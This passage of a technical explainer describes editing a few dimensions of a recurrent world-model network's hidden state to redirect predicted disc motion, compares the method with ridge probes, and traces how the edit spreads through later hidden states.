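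Even deleting the covariance direction does not cleanly test whether a network needs an observable, because the deletion also removes whatever varies with that observable. In example C, the output depends on a ball's radius and not on its mass, but deleting the covariance direction for mass removes 87% of the output's variance.

### An edit that redirects later motion

In a small simulated world, editing a few dimensions of a network's hidden state changed the motion it later predicted to match a requested velocity. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained a recurrent network to predict the motion of two discs that can collide in a box. The network receives noisy positions and velocities and has a hidden state of 192 numbers. Its training data include ordinary trajectories and copies in which one velocity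 component changes partway through.

They built the edit as follows:

1. Take 1,024 pairs of trajectories that are identical up to the seventh time step, where one velocity component of one disc differs. Run the network on both and subtract the hidden states.
2. Find the r directions that capture the most of these differences, by singular value decomposition.
3. Fit a ridge regression that predicts how far to move along each direction from the current positions and velocities and the requested change in velocity.
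4. Add the resulting vector to the hidden state once, then let the network predict 12 further steps without any new input.

They selected r by its effect on the predicted motion. Of the values they tried, 1 and 2 failed and 4 was the smallest that worked. They don't assign physical meanings to the four directions, but two discs with two velocity components each allow exactly four kinds of edit, so r = 4 may reflect the set of edits requested.

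With every setting fixed, Liu and Chen repeated the procedure on three newly trained networks. In two of them, 87% to 100% of the test cases met all the criteria for following the requested trajectory. The third succeeded in 97% of cases with collisions but only 71% of those without, which counted as a failure. Random edits of the same size failed in all three networks, and edits meant for the other disc or another time did not produce the requested motion either. The edit also succeeded in about 90% of cases that changed both velocity components of a disc at once, although the regression was fitted without any such changes. The success rate was 97% when the network received the changed velocities as input.

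### How the edit differs from a ridge direction

A ridge probe predicts velocity from activations, using states in which velocity varies along with everything else. Liu and Chen instead predict the change in the hidden state from a requested change in velocity, using pairs that differ only in one velocity component at the moment of the edit. The directions come from the network's response to that change. In their method, only the number of directions depends on the output, whereas distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts the directions themselves to improve the output.

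The small examples show why matched pairs help. When q increases by 1 and everything else is held fixed, the activations change by (1, 0) in example A, (1, 1) in example B and (1, 0) in example C. Adding these vectors to the activations changes the output by 1, 1 and 0, which is correct in all three examples, whereas no single ridge penalty gave the correct result in both B and C.

The method requires matched pairs, which are easy to produce in a simulator and hard to produce with ordinary video. Liu and Chen also trained these networks on edited trajectories, and a network trained only on ordinary motion might not respond to the edit as well. A similar edit for a disc's position failed the controls for specificity, so the method does not work for every observable.

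Liu and Chen do not include a velocity probe's direction among their controls. Their study is therefore evidence that a small edit can work, but not that an edit along a ridge probe's direction would have worked less well in the same network. It would be easy to test this by fitting ridge probes for the four velocity components to the same hidden states and making edits of the same size along the probes' directions.

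### Where the edit goes next

In a sequel, *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) followed the edit after it entered the network. After one step, only 0.8% to 13.7% of the squared size of the difference between the edited and unedited hidden states remained within the original four dimensions, depending on the network. The edit continued to affect the motion, but through other directions in the hidden state.

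These directions can be predicted from the matrix of derivatives at each step, which describes how a small change in the hidden state alters the next hidden state. Multiplying the four original directions by these matrices in sequence gives four new directions for each later time. The new directions captured 86.9% to 97.4% of the difference after one step and 87.8% to 98.3% after twelve. They depend on the trajectory, so a velocity direction fitted at one moment may miss most of the effect of the same velocity change a step later.

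Chen and Liu also calculated the derivatives of the next eight predicted states with respect to all 192 hidden coordinates. These derivatives correspond to u in the slope formula for the small examples, which a ridge fit does not provide. When they pushed the hidden state slightly along 52 directions, the derivatives accurately ranked the sizes of the effects. For the full velocity edit, a single set of derivatives left substantial errors because the network's response is not linear over that distance. An analyst could use the same derivatives to check whether a small push along a velocity probe's direction affects the predicted motion.
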